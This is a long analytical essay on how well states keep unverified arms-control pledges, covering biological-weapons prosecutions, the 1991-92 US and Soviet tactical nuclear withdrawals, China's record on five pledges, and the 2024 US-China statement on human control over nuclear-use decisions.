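Almost everyone convicted under these laws has been a private individual, and many of the best-known cases involve ricin, a poison from castor beans. In 1995, a jury convicted Douglas Baker and Leroy Wheeler, members of an anti-government group in Minnesota, of possessing ricin for use as a weapon. These were the first convictions under the American Act. Pascale Ferrier, who had mailed ricin to President Donald Trump, was sentenced to almost 22 years in prison in 2023. A German court sentenced an Islamist to ten years in 2020 for making ricin in his Cologne flat. British prosecutors have instead charged ricin makers under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, because toxins fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

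For its first decade the American law was weak even against private offenders. As first passed, the U.S. Congress's *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) let the government seize germs that had no apparent peaceful use, but the owner could be imprisoned only if prosecutors proved that he meant them as a weapon. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, for misrepresenting his laboratory to the supplier.

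After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, a senator told a U.S. congressional hearing that until a few weeks earlier an ordinary citizen could legally have stockpiled it. By then, Congress had made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a type or quantity of germs that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a government scientist, Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins acted against the wishes of the government that employed him, and it had good reason to pursue him.

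None of the four governments is known to have prosecuted anyone for making germ weapons on its orders. In Britain, there may have been nothing to prosecute. The lack of prosecutions is more significant in Russia, where nobody went on trial even though the government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia had a good legal reason not to hold trials, because a criminal law should not punish people for what they did before it existed. But that reason applied because the Soviet Union had failed to pass a law in 1975.

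People who worked on state programmes have occasionally been tried after their side lost power, as some Japanese servicemen were in 1949. South Africa tried Wouter Basson for murder, fraud and drug offences rather than for breaking the convention, and he was acquitted. American forces detained Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in Iraq's germ programme, in 2003 and released her without charge two years later. That record would do little to deter a scientist from joining a secret programme.

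Convictions can't show how many people a law deterred. Matthew Meselson told Congress in 1990 that the American statute would make citizens and companies less likely to help anyone obtain biological weapons, and everyone under American law more alert to the ban (House Judiciary Committee, *Biological Weapons Act of 1989*, 1990).

The CIA's hidden shellfish toxin suggests how this might work. By keeping it, Nathan Gordon disobeyed a presidential directive but broke no criminal law on biological weapons. Today the same decision could bring ten years in prison. His excuse that the toxin was a chemical would fail, because the statute covers toxins "whatever" their origin or method of production. Gordon acted without his director's knowledge, so a prosecutor would have had no political reason to spare him. National laws are probably most useful when, as in this case, the leadership wants to keep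 the pledge and a subordinate doesn't.

### Refusing an order and reporting a violation

Neither the British nor the American Act has a clause to protect an official who refuses to work on a biological weapon or who reports such work. They help the refuser indirectly, by making the order unlawful, because soldiers in both countries have to obey only lawful orders. Article 42 of Russia's criminal code explicitly protects a person who refuses an order he knows to be illegal, and someone who commits a deliberate crime on such an order is still liable. Under China's law on civil servants, which doesn't govern soldiers, an official who objects to an order must usually carry it out if his superior insists, but he shares the blame if the order was obviously illegal.

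These protections depend on the scientist knowing that the order is illegal, and the cover stories at the Soviet institutes kept most of the staff from being sure of that. A government can also punish a refusal without going to court. It can withdraw the scientist's security clearance, which ends the career of anyone who works on secret projects.

Reporting is more dangerous than refusing, because the evidence is usually secret. Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law does not cover the armed forces or the intelligence services, and officials who leak secrets cannot defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. American intelligence employees have a better route, because they can take a classified complaint to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, which do not answer to the president. Giving classified information to a newspaper is still a crime.

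Russia's treatment of Vil Mirzayanov shows what can happen without such a route. In September 1992 Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, revealed in a newspaper that the programme had continued to develop new nerve agents. The security service arrested him the following month for disclosing state secrets, about six months after Yeltsin's decree on biological weapons. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. Mirzayanov had not exposed a treaty violation, because no treaty yet banned possession of chemical weapons, but a biologist who revealed similar work on biological weapons would have had little reason to expect better treatment.

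To remedy this, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, proposed national laws giving every citizen the right and the duty to report a banned weapons programme to an international body. He called this societal verification. For biological weapons, such laws would raise the chance of exposure without foreign visits, because any laboratory worker could report a violation. None of the four countries has such a law for biological weapons. It would also work worst where it was most needed, since a government prepared to build the weapons in secret would probably ignore the law that protected the informer.

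## The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw many of his country's short-range nuclear weapons from service and destroy a large share of them. Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended the Soviet promise for Russia in January 1992. NTI estimates that these announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons. It was the largest withdrawal of nuclear weapons in history, and no treaty or national law required it. No foreign inspector checked the result. The initiatives offer a rare chance to compare two unverified pledges by the same state, because the Soviet government had also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had been breaking since 1975.

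### What the three presidents promised

Short-range nuclear weapons, which officials call tactical, are meant for use on or near a battlefield and include artillery shells, torpedoes and bombs for fighter aircraft. In his speech of 27 September, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush argued that the Soviet Union could no longer realistically invade Western Europe with little warning. The United States therefore had much less use for weapons meant to stop such an invasion.

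Bush had telephoned Gorbachev that morning. According to the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), Gorbachev asked Bush to confirm that the United States was acting alone and only inviting him to follow. Bush did, and Gorbachev gave a positive answer in principle. He announced his own measures on 5 October, eight days after the speech.

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
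|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Destroy all, and make no more |
| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all | Destroy all, and make no more |
| Anti-aircraft missile warheads | None left | Withdraw all, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Naval weapons | Withdraw all, destroy many | Withdraw all, destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | Keep | Store centrally if the US does too | Destroy half, store the rest if the US does too |

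Both leaders also made promises about long-range weapons. Bush took all the Air Force's strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). Gorbachev took 503 long-range missiles off alert and suspended nuclear tests for a year, although Bush had told him by phone that Washington was reluctant to discuss testing.

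The American promises covered about 1,300 artillery shells, 850 missile warheads and 500 weapons that ships and submarines normally carried. The Soviet numbers were much larger and less certain. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) put the Soviet stock at between 7,500 and 15,000 warheads. It estimated that Gorbachev's unilateral promises meant destroying 4,000 to 9,000 of these and moving another 1,300 to 2,800 into central storage. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms expert, later put the stock at 21,700, of which Moscow had promised to destroy 13,700. NTI's figure of 17,000 withdrawn weapons is more plausible if Arbatov's estimate is right than if the American one is.

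### Promising without a bargain

In reciprocal unilateral pledges like these, each government announces what it will do and invites the other to match it, but does not make its own steps depend on the reply. The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended a similar method in 1962, although he imagined a series of small steps that would slowly build trust, whereas Bush began with a very large one. Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Bush's plan required Soviet cooperation only for its proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. Her longer case study for the National Defense University (2012) describes how a small group wrote the plan in great secrecy in about three weeks.

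Making unilateral pledges let governments avoid arguing about equal numbers. The Soviet Union had many more nuclear weapons for its ground forces than the United States, and according to the Director of Central Intelligence, it had hoped to trade this advantage for limits on Western aircraft. In an ordinary negotiation, Soviet diplomats would have been foolish to give it up without getting something in return, but Gorbachev pledged to give it up just over a week after Bush announced the American withdrawals.

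But neither government gave up everything the other wanted. The day after Gorbachev's announcement, the American official Reginald Bartholomew met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Aleksei Obukhov, in Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), Obukhov proposed that both sides destroy all their short-range naval weapons and put their aircraft bombs in central storage. Bartholomew replied that the Pentagon would not welcome the proposal on bombs, and that keeping some naval weapons served international stability.

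The Soviet side was equally unwilling to accept an American proposal to abolish land-based missiles with several warheads. General Fyodor Ladygin objected that the United States already had twice as many warheads on submarines and three times as many on bombers. He said that abolishing the land-based missiles would turn an overall balance of one to one into two to one in America's favour. The proposal went into START II, which provided for inspections but never took effect.

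The announcements were also vague. American analysts could not tell whether "central storage" meant the 28 large national depots, or whether those depots had enough room. Bartholomew wanted to clarify such details, but he refused to negotiate over steps that each side was taking on its own.

### Why nobody waited for inspectors

The haste came from fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and Bush began discussing a response with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, immediately after the coup failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. Soviet short-range warheads were in 146 places, about 40 per cent of them outside Russia, and several republics were moving towards independence. There were also 3,429 long-range warheads outside Russia, according to the National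 Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), and the initiatives did not remove them.

The START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union lasted only three months after Bush's speech. The National Security Council's *Tactical Systems Paper* (1991), a draft outline from 31 October, warned that breakaway republics, rebellious military units, terrorists or profiteers might seize nuclear weapons. Ukraine opposed sending its warheads to Russia but had no plant that could dismantle them. The draft suggested removing the fuses and the tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion, so that anyone who captured a depot would not get working bombs.

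Verification would also have been technically difficult. Most of the guns, missiles and aircraft could use conventional as well as nuclear munitions. The Soviet army had about 9,000 nuclear-capable artillery pieces in active units, and inspectors who counted them would have learned little about the number of nuclear shells. They would have had to count the warheads in storage, which no arms treaty had ever required and which would have exposed some of the most secret sites in both countries.

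American officials did consider checks. The same draft proposed putting identifying tags on every Soviet nuclear weapon and stationing people at the depots. It also raised the question of whether the United States was prepared to take any of these steps for its own weapons scheduled for dismantling. Bartholomew had already offered regular information about the schedule and methods of destruction, a much less intrusive measure, and expected the same from Moscow. Officials could think of ways to check the initiatives, so NTI's description of them as "non-verifiable" is a little too strong. But those checks would have required time that officials did not have and access that neither military wanted to give.

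Washington could accept the lack of inspectors more easily because its most urgent concern was where the warheads were. If Moscow had promised to destroy a shell, keeping it in a guarded Russian depot for ten years was a breach, but the shell was much safer there than in a republic on the edge of civil war.

### Withdrawal, destruction and later complaints

The United States finished its withdrawals in nine months. In *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, Bush (1992) announced on 2 July that every weapon he had ordered home was back on American territory. Destroying the weapons took much longer. Workers dismantled the last nuclear artillery shell in 2003, and the Navy kept nuclear-armed Tomahawk cruise missiles in storage until the Obama administration retired them.

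Moscow also turned its promises into orders. Bush received *Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps* in Madrid on 29 October, and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev kept a copy. The report set deadlines for destroying naval weapons (1995), anti-aircraft warheads (1996), nuclear mines (1998), and missile warheads and artillery shells (2000). It also announced a committee of ministries and republics to supervise the work. We would expect such orders if the guidance channel was operating. The Soviet Union issued nothing comparable for its biological weapons programme after it signed the convention.

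The republics that inherited the weapons agreed in December 1991 to move all the short-range warheads to Russia by July 1992. Ukraine suspended its shipments in March because it doubted that Russia was destroying the warheads, but it soon resumed them, and the last shipment left in early May. In his July statement, Bush praised Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus for pledging to honour the Soviet commitments, but added that it was important to finish carrying them out.

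Much less is known about what happened to the warheads inside Russia. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who headed the organisation that guards them, said Russia had destroyed all of the ground forces' warheads, 60 per cent of the anti-aircraft warheads, half of the air force's and 30 per cent of the navy's. If his figures are right, Russia had met Yeltsin's targets except for a small shortfall in naval warheads, although it finished destroying the ground forces' warheads years late. No outsider has confirmed any of them.

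In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments under the 1991 and 1992 initiatives. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the initiatives had been a gesture of goodwill rather than an obligation. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 listed the initiatives among the commitments that Russia was violating.

The strongest complaint concerns missiles. In October 1991 Bartholomew asked whether the Soviet Union would keep any nuclear warheads for ground-launched missiles below intercontinental range, and Obukhov said it would not. But in May 2024 the Russian Defence Ministry announced that crews of the Iskander, a short-range missile, had practised loading it with "special" munitions, the Russian military's usual term for nuclear ones. Russia has openly abandoned that part of the pledge.

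Even so, most of the Soviet short-range arsenal is gone. American officials estimate that Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 such warheads. The stock fell by 73 per cent using the lowest estimate for 1991 (7,500) and the highest for today, and by 95 per cent using Arbatov's figure for 1991 and the lowest estimate for today. Some of the decline would have happened without any pledge, because Soviet warheads aged quickly and Russia had little money in the 1990s to replace them.

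The American pledge may not last either. Bush had said that ships would not carry short-range nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances", which left room for exceptions. In 2023 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, to be ready by 2034.

### Why the nuclear pledge held better than the biological one

The four obvious differences between the cases are reciprocity, the leaders' own wishes, visibility and interests. Reciprocity explains the least. Bush's offer hurried Gorbachev, who had made similar proposals years earlier without getting such results (National Security Archive, 2016). But the United States had also given up its biological weapons first, and the Soviet Union still expanded its own programme.

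The leaders' wishes seem a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Brezhnev's government approved violating the biological weapons pledge, and Gorbachev's wanted the nuclear withdrawal. Yeltsin wanted to carry out both pledges. The armed forces collected the nuclear warheads within months, but military and Biopreparat officials obstructed his decree against offensive biological work. A leader's support was probably necessary in both cases, but it was not enough to carry out the biological pledge.

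Visibility helped with the withdrawal part of the nuclear pledge. The governments of Ukraine and Belarus could watch the weapons leave by train, and American sailors and diplomats could look for signs that Soviet ships had stopped carrying nuclear weapons. Nobody abroad could watch the dismantling, which Russia finished late and can't prove. This fits the idea that states keep promises that others can see them keep. However, the United States also withdrew its weapons quickly and took more than a decade to dismantle them all, with no sign that it was hiding anything. Dismantling a nuclear warhead is slow and dangerous, so a slow pace is poor evidence of cheating.

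The remaining difference is in interests, and it explains the outcome best. By 1991 Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, so the army no longer planned a rapid advance into the West that would require nuclear shells. The warheads in the other republics had become a danger to Moscow, so in the earlier model's terms, the gain from leaving them there had fallen below zero. The Russian military also lost little by complying, because it got the warheads under its own control and kept thousands of long-range ones, whereas the managers of the biological programme stood to lose their institutes.

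American interests were similar. In *A World Transformed* (1998), the memoir he wrote with Bush, Scowcroft recalled that the short-range weapons in Europe would have exploded mainly on German soil, and that nuclear weapons on ships caused trouble with allies whose ports the Navy wanted to visit. Bush was not risking much, because an American missile submarine could still have destroyed the 50 largest Soviet cities, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out.

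All this is close to a pure selection effect. Moscow had apparently brought its warheads home from Germany and Poland before Bush or Gorbachev announced his pledge, and it would have tried to recover those in the republics whatever Bush did. But the pledges probably changed what happened to the warheads afterward. American analysts thought that, without Bush's offer, Moscow would have used the prospect of talks to argue for keeping the weapons under central control. It might then have stored thousands of shells and missile warheads as bargaining chips instead of promising to destroy them all. Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a reason to make that promise at once, while the Soviet government still existed.

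## China's record with unverified pledges

China has often promised restraint that other governments could not fully verify, and there is sharp disagreement about how well it keeps such promises. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, calls its record of keeping arms control commitments "poor" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but gives no examples. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, claims strict compliance with more than 20 treaties.

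Five pledges that China made between 1964 and 2015 suggest a more mixed record, though much depends on their exact wording. None is a treaty, although China also signed the test ban treaty in 1996.

| Pledge | Key words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No first use of nuclear weapons, 1964 | China will "never at any time and under any circumstances" use them first | How many weapons China may have, and how ready to fire |
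| Nuclear test moratorium, 1996 | "a moratorium on nuclear testing" from 30 July | How small an explosion counts, and when the moratorium ends |
| Missile exports, 1992, 1994 and 2000 | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km (1994) | Shorter-range missiles, parts and technology |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Not to "conduct or knowingly support" theft of trade secrets to help companies | Spying for military or political purposes |
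| Spratly Islands, 2015 | China "does not intend to pursue militarization" | What counts as militarisation, and whether the intention may change |

### No first use of nuclear weapons

China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons on 16 October 1964, the day it exploded its first atomic bomb. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) also called the previous year's treaty restricting nuclear tests "a big fraud" and proposed a world summit at which nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons at all.

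Beijing still describes the pledge as unconditional. In January 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use, and it renewed the proposal in 2024. The white paper calls the pledge and China's defensive strategy "the most practical measure of transparency", and says openness about intentions matters most at present. China is in effect asking others to trust its policy without counting its warheads. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) says the document may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal.

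American officials doubt that China's no-first-use pledge would hold if China were losing a war, and some Chinese officials have encouraged that doubt. In 1996 Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, reportedly said that the pledge did not apply to Taiwan because Taiwan was a Chinese province. In 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons to an American conventional attack on its territory. The Chinese government described Zhu's remarks as his personal opinion and reaffirmed the pledge.

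The forces China built are better evidence of how it treated its no-first-use pledge than the fact that it has never used a nuclear weapon, since no other state has used one since 1945 either. For decades China had few missiles that could reach the United States, kept most warheads apart from them and had no good way to detect an incoming attack. In the 1980s it also tested a neutron bomb, a weapon suited to stopping tanks, but apparently never deployed it. These choices fit a force meant only for retaliation, but they also fit a poor country for which striking a superpower first would have been suicidal, so the pledge may have ruled out very little that China would otherwise have done.

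China gives up more by keeping its pledge now that it has other options. The Pentagon estimates that the Chinese stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China has also dug hundreds of missile silos, and it says in the white paper that it is improving its early warning and rapid response. American analysts think China wants to be able to launch when it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Beijing could call that retaliation, but if the alarm were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons. Counting the silos by satellite doesn't reveal what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis.

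### The nuclear test moratorium

China announced its moratorium on 29 July 1996, the day of its last acknowledged test. Earlier that year, the government had said it would test once more, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then stop. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) called the moratorium a response to the appeals of states without nuclear weapons. It also described China's nuclear force as "capable and effective", so China may have had less need for further tests. Stopping still involved some sacrifice, because China had conducted only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

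Outsiders can check much of this pledge. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has 307 certified monitoring facilities around the world. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) said these facilities could identify a nuclear explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The organization cannot send inspectors to look for smaller explosions until the treaty takes effect, which requires nine more states, including China and the United States, to ratify it.

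The American accusation concerns a smaller explosion. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nor, China's test site, about 450 miles (720 km) away.

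Beijing called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song relied on CTBTO's first statement that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But the network cannot identify tests below 500 tonnes, so the statement could not rule out a small one. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, cites both that statement and a second, issued eleven days later, in which CTBTO reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. CTBTO could not tell what had caused them.

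The positions CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 km apart. That distance counts against Yeaw's account of a single explosion, although positions calculated from such faint signals can be badly wrong. Seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the mix of waves consistent with an explosion but did not rule out an earthquake, because they had good data from only one station. Ben Dando, who heads the work, told NPR that "we can't really confirm or deny" a test (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

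In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the monitoring data again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals shaped like those of past events. He found 30 events in the region between 21 and 23 June. Twenty occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. The only one in CTBTO's reviewed bulletin had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. He neither identified a nuclear explosion nor ruled one out.

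The American claim is at least physically possible. A common formula, based on Soviet tests in hard rock, puts magnitude at 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ of the yield in kilotons, so a magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about 5 tons. Liang cites a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield 20 to 40 times, so the true yield could have been roughly 100 to 200 tons. A successful test of that size could help China improve its warhead designs. But the formula is unreliable for such small events, and a conventional explosion of 5 tons could produce a similar magnitude. Kitov also warns that gas from a nuclear explosion might leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

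There are also political reasons for caution. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such a test, almost five years after the alleged explosion. DiNanno made the accusation immediately after mentioning President Donald Trump's order to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. American agencies may have reanalysed old data or released secret evidence late, but Washington also had a motive to find a Chinese test.

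The United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the allegations against China. So far, China appears to have refrained from explosions large enough for the monitors to identify, but the public evidence cannot settle whether it has broken the moratorium with smaller ones.

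### Missile exports

In the early 1990s American officials believed that China was selling Pakistan the M-11, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In February 1992 China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. In return, the United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies. Chinese officials argued that the guidelines did not cover the M-11 because its stated range was just under 300 km.

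That range, however, assumed a payload of about 800 kg, and the missile would fly farther with 500 kg. In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions over M-11 equipment sent to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise and said it had no choice but to reconsider it. In October 1994 China accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" counted, which brought the M-11 under the ban, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions again. But the new promise covered only complete missiles, not the parts or machinery for making them. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Pakistan had received M-11s and that China was helping it build a missile factory.

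In November 2000 China promised not to help any country, "in any way", to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and said it would publish export controls. Within a year the United States had sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan, and the two governments disagreed over whether the promise covered contracts signed before it. China published its regulations in August 2002. They required exporters to obtain licences and included a control list close to that of the Missile Technology Control Regime.

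China seems to have stopped selling complete missiles to Pakistan before these rules, and by 2002 Pakistan could make more of its own, so the rules do not fully explain China's restraint. But they gave Chinese officials a legal basis for refusing exports and bound companies that a diplomatic promise did not. Evan Medeiros argued in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American pressure and incentives did much to change Chinese policy, and that Chinese institutions gradually came to support the new controls.

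China's enforcement has been uneven. In 2014 American prosecutors charged the Chinese trader Li Fangwei with evading sanctions imposed over his supplies to Iran's missile programme, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. China did not hand him over. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022) report in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* that Washington sanctioned three more Chinese entities in 2021 over supplies to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Beijing rejects such sanctions as illegal and says it enforces its own laws.

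A government sale would be a more serious breach. *Newsweek* reported in 2014 that China had sold Saudi Arabia DF-21 missiles, which can fly well over 1,000 km, and that the CIA had first checked that they could not carry nuclear warheads. If the report is right, China broke the plain words of its 1994 promise and the United States acquiesced. Outsiders can see finished missiles on parade or at a base, but they often learn of components only when customs officers seize them or intelligence agencies trace the payments.

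### Commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft by Chinese hackers of the personnel files of millions of American government employees.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese state interests, and found that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions that Chinese officials were anxious to avoid before Xi's visit. These threats explain the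 start of the decline better than the promise does.

Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to steal secrets for private clients. Much of the work then moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect better concealment. Other Chinese groups turned to targets in Russia and elsewhere in Asia. The promise may have helped keep the number of intrusions down for a year or two, because it gave American officials a standard to cite and Chinese leaders a reason to restrain their hackers.

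In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the United States charged two men with working in association with the Ministry of State Security to steal secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. China's Foreign Ministry called the charges fabricated and accused the United States of large-scale hacking. The white paper makes the same accusation against "a certain country", and its chapter on cybersecurity does not mention the 2015 promise.

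Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a particular group, but whether the intrusion broke the promise depends on why the group stole the data. A stolen jet engine design could help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer.

### The Spratly Islands

At the same press conference, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several governments claim. China had recently turned seven of the reefs into artificial islands and was building runways about 3 km long on three of them.

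In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at a Washington research institute, published satellite photographs showing anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. China's Defence Ministry replied that a man facing armed threats at his door would at least get a slingshot ready. In May 2018 the broadcaster CNBC reported, citing American intelligence, that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest islands. The Foreign Ministry did not deny the report, but said China was entitled to put necessary defences on its own territory and that American naval patrols were the real militarisation.

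A runway protected by missiles is militarised by any ordinary meaning of the word. Xi had described an intention, which can change, but his listeners surely took it as a promise. This is the clearest of the five failures and the easiest to see from abroad. The American navy withdrew China's invitation to a large Pacific exercise in 2018, and in 2020 Washington restricted exports to companies that had helped build the islands. China kept the missiles, which it valued more than the exercise or the trade.

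### How Beijing interprets its promises

China tends to claim that its pledges permit whatever their wording leaves open, as it did with the M-11 missile's range and the word "militarization". Abram and Antonia Chayes expected officials bound by a treaty to argue about what its words permit, and Chinese officials do. But in both cases they were defending something China was already doing, so their arguments are poor evidence that the wording restrained China.

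Beijing also treats its promises as conditional on American behaviour, even when the text sets no such condition. It threatened to abandon its missile assurances after the 1993 sanctions, and it cited American patrols to justify the weapons on the Spratlys. According to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), in July 2024 it ended talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks, citing arms sales to Taiwan. No first use is the exception, at least officially, because China has kept that pledge through much worse relations with both superpowers.

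Domestic regulation seems to help when the government wants to control its companies. In the earlier model, licences and penalties add to internal obstruction. In December 2024, China replaced its 2002 missile rules with broader regulations on all goods with both civilian and military uses. But licensing requirements do not stop a sale that the leadership wants, and the Biosecurity Law leaves the armed forces under separate rules. No published regulation requires the Ministry of State Security to keep the cyber pledge.

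China does accept some inspections. According to the white paper, it had received 701 under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. China also supports a legally binding inspection protocol for biological weapons. The United States has questioned in its compliance reports whether China ever fully dismantled an old biological weapons programme, but China says in the white paper that it "fully and rigorously" meets its obligations.

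### American political commitments

The United States has interpreted its own promises in similar ways. It has kept a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992, but Trump's order in October 2025 put the moratorium in doubt. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the United States cast the only vote that year against a United Nations resolution supporting the test ban treaty. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, a set of political commitments, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

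American promises about Taiwan are the closest comparison. Ronald Reagan assured Taiwan's leaders in 1982 that the United States would not discuss arms sales to the island with China. According to Davenport, Trump discussed them with Xi in May 2026 and dismissed the idea that "an agreement that was signed in 1982" should have stopped him. He also called a pending sale worth at least $12 billion "a very good negotiating chip".

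In August 1982 the United States had also told China that it "intends gradually to reduce" arms sales to Taiwan and would not exceed the level of recent years. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, which was hard to reconcile with that pledge. When Reagan made the promise, he wrote in a secret memorandum that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He hinted at this condition in public, but Washington did not publish the memorandum until 2019.

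## American and Chinese statements on military AI, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a single sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi apparently accepted a much wider limit on military AI, but the only detailed description of it comes from an American official in a television interview. These pledges give the two governments much less text to argue over than Reagan's promise about arms sales to Taiwan, which was in a published communiqué.

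### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Foreign Ministry published the same commitment in nearly identical words. Both accounts also include the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. Governments normally write their own summaries of such meetings and stress different things, so diplomats had almost certainly negotiated this wording in advance. The Lima statement was therefore a real joint commitment, although neither president signed anything.

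The Lima statement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president ordered a nuclear strike in response, a human would still have made the decision. Two months before Lima, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a broader rule at a summit in Seoul. It called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include the warning software.

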